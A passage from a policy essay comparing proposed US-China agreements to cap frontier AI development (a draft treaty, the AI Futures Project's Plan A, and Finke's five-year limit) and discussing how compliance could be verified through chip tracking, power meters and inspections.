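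The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Without that restriction, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about a ninth as many in two years, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, and propose to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

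The treaty's proponents acknowledge that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead" and risks leaking sensitive information. They accept both drawbacks because they think racing is likely to end in disaster. At first, though, the treaty would partly preserve the lead, because companies could keep using existing models and most of the best ones are American. China could object that the cap stopped it from training equally good models. American companies could no longer use their extra chips to build better ones.

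The treaty has no fixed end and might last for decades. Its restrictions could end once researchers had spent years solving safety problems and agreed that their methods worked. It would begin with steps to build confidence and transparency, since no government is ready to sign all of it. It would also need to bind countries other than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by those two alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

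### Plan A and the enforced tie

The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to keep developing AI, but slowly and together. *AI 2040* presents this proposal, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart five years later. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

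Before the pause, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same speed, and everyone in the world could use the resulting models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, says China might agree because it is losing the race and an "enforced tie" would be in its favour. The United States would give up its lead in return for Chinese participation rather than use it to get better terms, which reverses Bessent's argument.

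Plan A would also make research transparent. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, favors this because people could learn which work is dangerous and stop doing it. Sharing research also makes inspections less risky, since nobody can steal what has already been published. But it closes the capability gap that would give a leader time to respond, so Plan A relies on locating nearly every chip.

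The plan's supporters don't want the deal to last too long. The main worry in Astral Codex Ten is that it would collapse, as other arms agreements have, before researchers had made AI safe. Chips and methods would also keep improving until dangerous AI no longer needed a large data centre.

The forum post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* raises a different danger, which is that each country would gain the power to cripple the other's computing, and with it much of the other's economy. A country that came to depend less on AI chips might profit from shutting down everyone's. The deal could then become less stable as AI became more useful, even if neither side cheated on its research.

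### A limit with an end date

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such limits should end. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's and that China and the NATO countries sign a cap on training compute. AI would still improve under the cap through better data and methods.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members can't agree on them in time, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke included the early exit mainly in case a country outside the agreement threatened to catch up.

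The size of the lead affects which ending the members would choose. Finke suggests that with a larger lead, they could use conditions that track the danger more closely, even if those conditions were harder to verify or had little precedent. This assumes that the leader cares most about reducing risk. A leader that cared most about staying ahead might prefer a fixed date.

Under this design the United States would give up part of its advantage while the cap lasted, because extra chips would help less with training. It would regain that advantage afterward if it still had more chips. A five-year cap that began in 2027 would end in 2032, but Epoch AI's forecast of a severe Chinese chip shortage runs only to about 2030.

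| Design | What happens to the American lead | How long the limits last |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Partly frozen at first, then given up | Until AI is safe, possibly decades |
| Plan A | Shared in exchange for Chinese participation | About a decade, including a five-year pause |
| Finke | Partly suspended | Five years, then new terms, a two-year extension or an end |

Unlike the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, none of these designs relies mainly on compensating the leader by letting it give up its advantage in stages. A schedule for relaxing chip restrictions could do that, and might be easier to get approved in Washington than immediate parity. All three designs would last far longer than 18.9 months, so by Gan's reasoning they would need cheaper monitoring or slower chip growth than the example assumes. Lifland would accept either Plan A or the draft treaty, and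 would have the United States slow China down by other means if negotiations failed.

### Can anyone check?

David Sacks objected that nobody could verify limits on AI development. At present he is largely right. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology for checking how others use AI chips, and none of it is mature. Governments that wanted a reliable limit today would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

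The best reply is that frontier AI depends on large physical things. A handful of companies design the chips, a few factories make them, and the biggest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces. Sales records could help trace chips held elsewhere. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

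Counting chips helps even if some stay hidden. In Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing, a secret programme with as much compute as the leader closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. With 1.5 per cent of the leader's compute, it would take about 21 months, giving an inspector almost five times as long to find it.

The 98.5 per cent figure is ambitious, however. The high estimate of China's smuggled chips is more than five times the low one, so outsiders don't yet know the size of China's stock nearly that precisely. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's members say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

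Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show what it is being used for. A data centre can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. In this respect, chips resemble the aircraft factories of the 1930s more than the warships. IFP describes several tools that might distinguish these uses. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which gives clues about the type of computing. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the computations to check whether they match what the owner declared. Or an AI system that both sides trust could examine the confidential records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

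Missile negotiators solved a similar problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections at its own factories. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles gave inspectors access to only one missile production site. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Coe and Vaynman credit this narrower approach with making the treaty possible.

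Astral Codex Ten expects comparable technology for data centres to take one or two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Friedman adds that each country would still have to trust the inspectors and the other country's first declaration of its chips. The shorter estimate looks optimistic for a field this small, although much of the delay comes from shortages of money and staff. IFP proposes a contest in which teams with real chips sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught.

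Intelligence agencies could begin monitoring with less cooperation between governments. IFP wants American agencies to track foreign data centres using satellite images, infrared sensors and chip sales, partly because a deal might come before better monitoring tools are ready. The two governments could also exchange lists of their largest data centres, which would reveal few training secrets and be useful to both countries whichever was ahead. A country that knew where its rival's chips were would have more time to respond if a later limit failed, though the lists themselves wouldn't limit anything.
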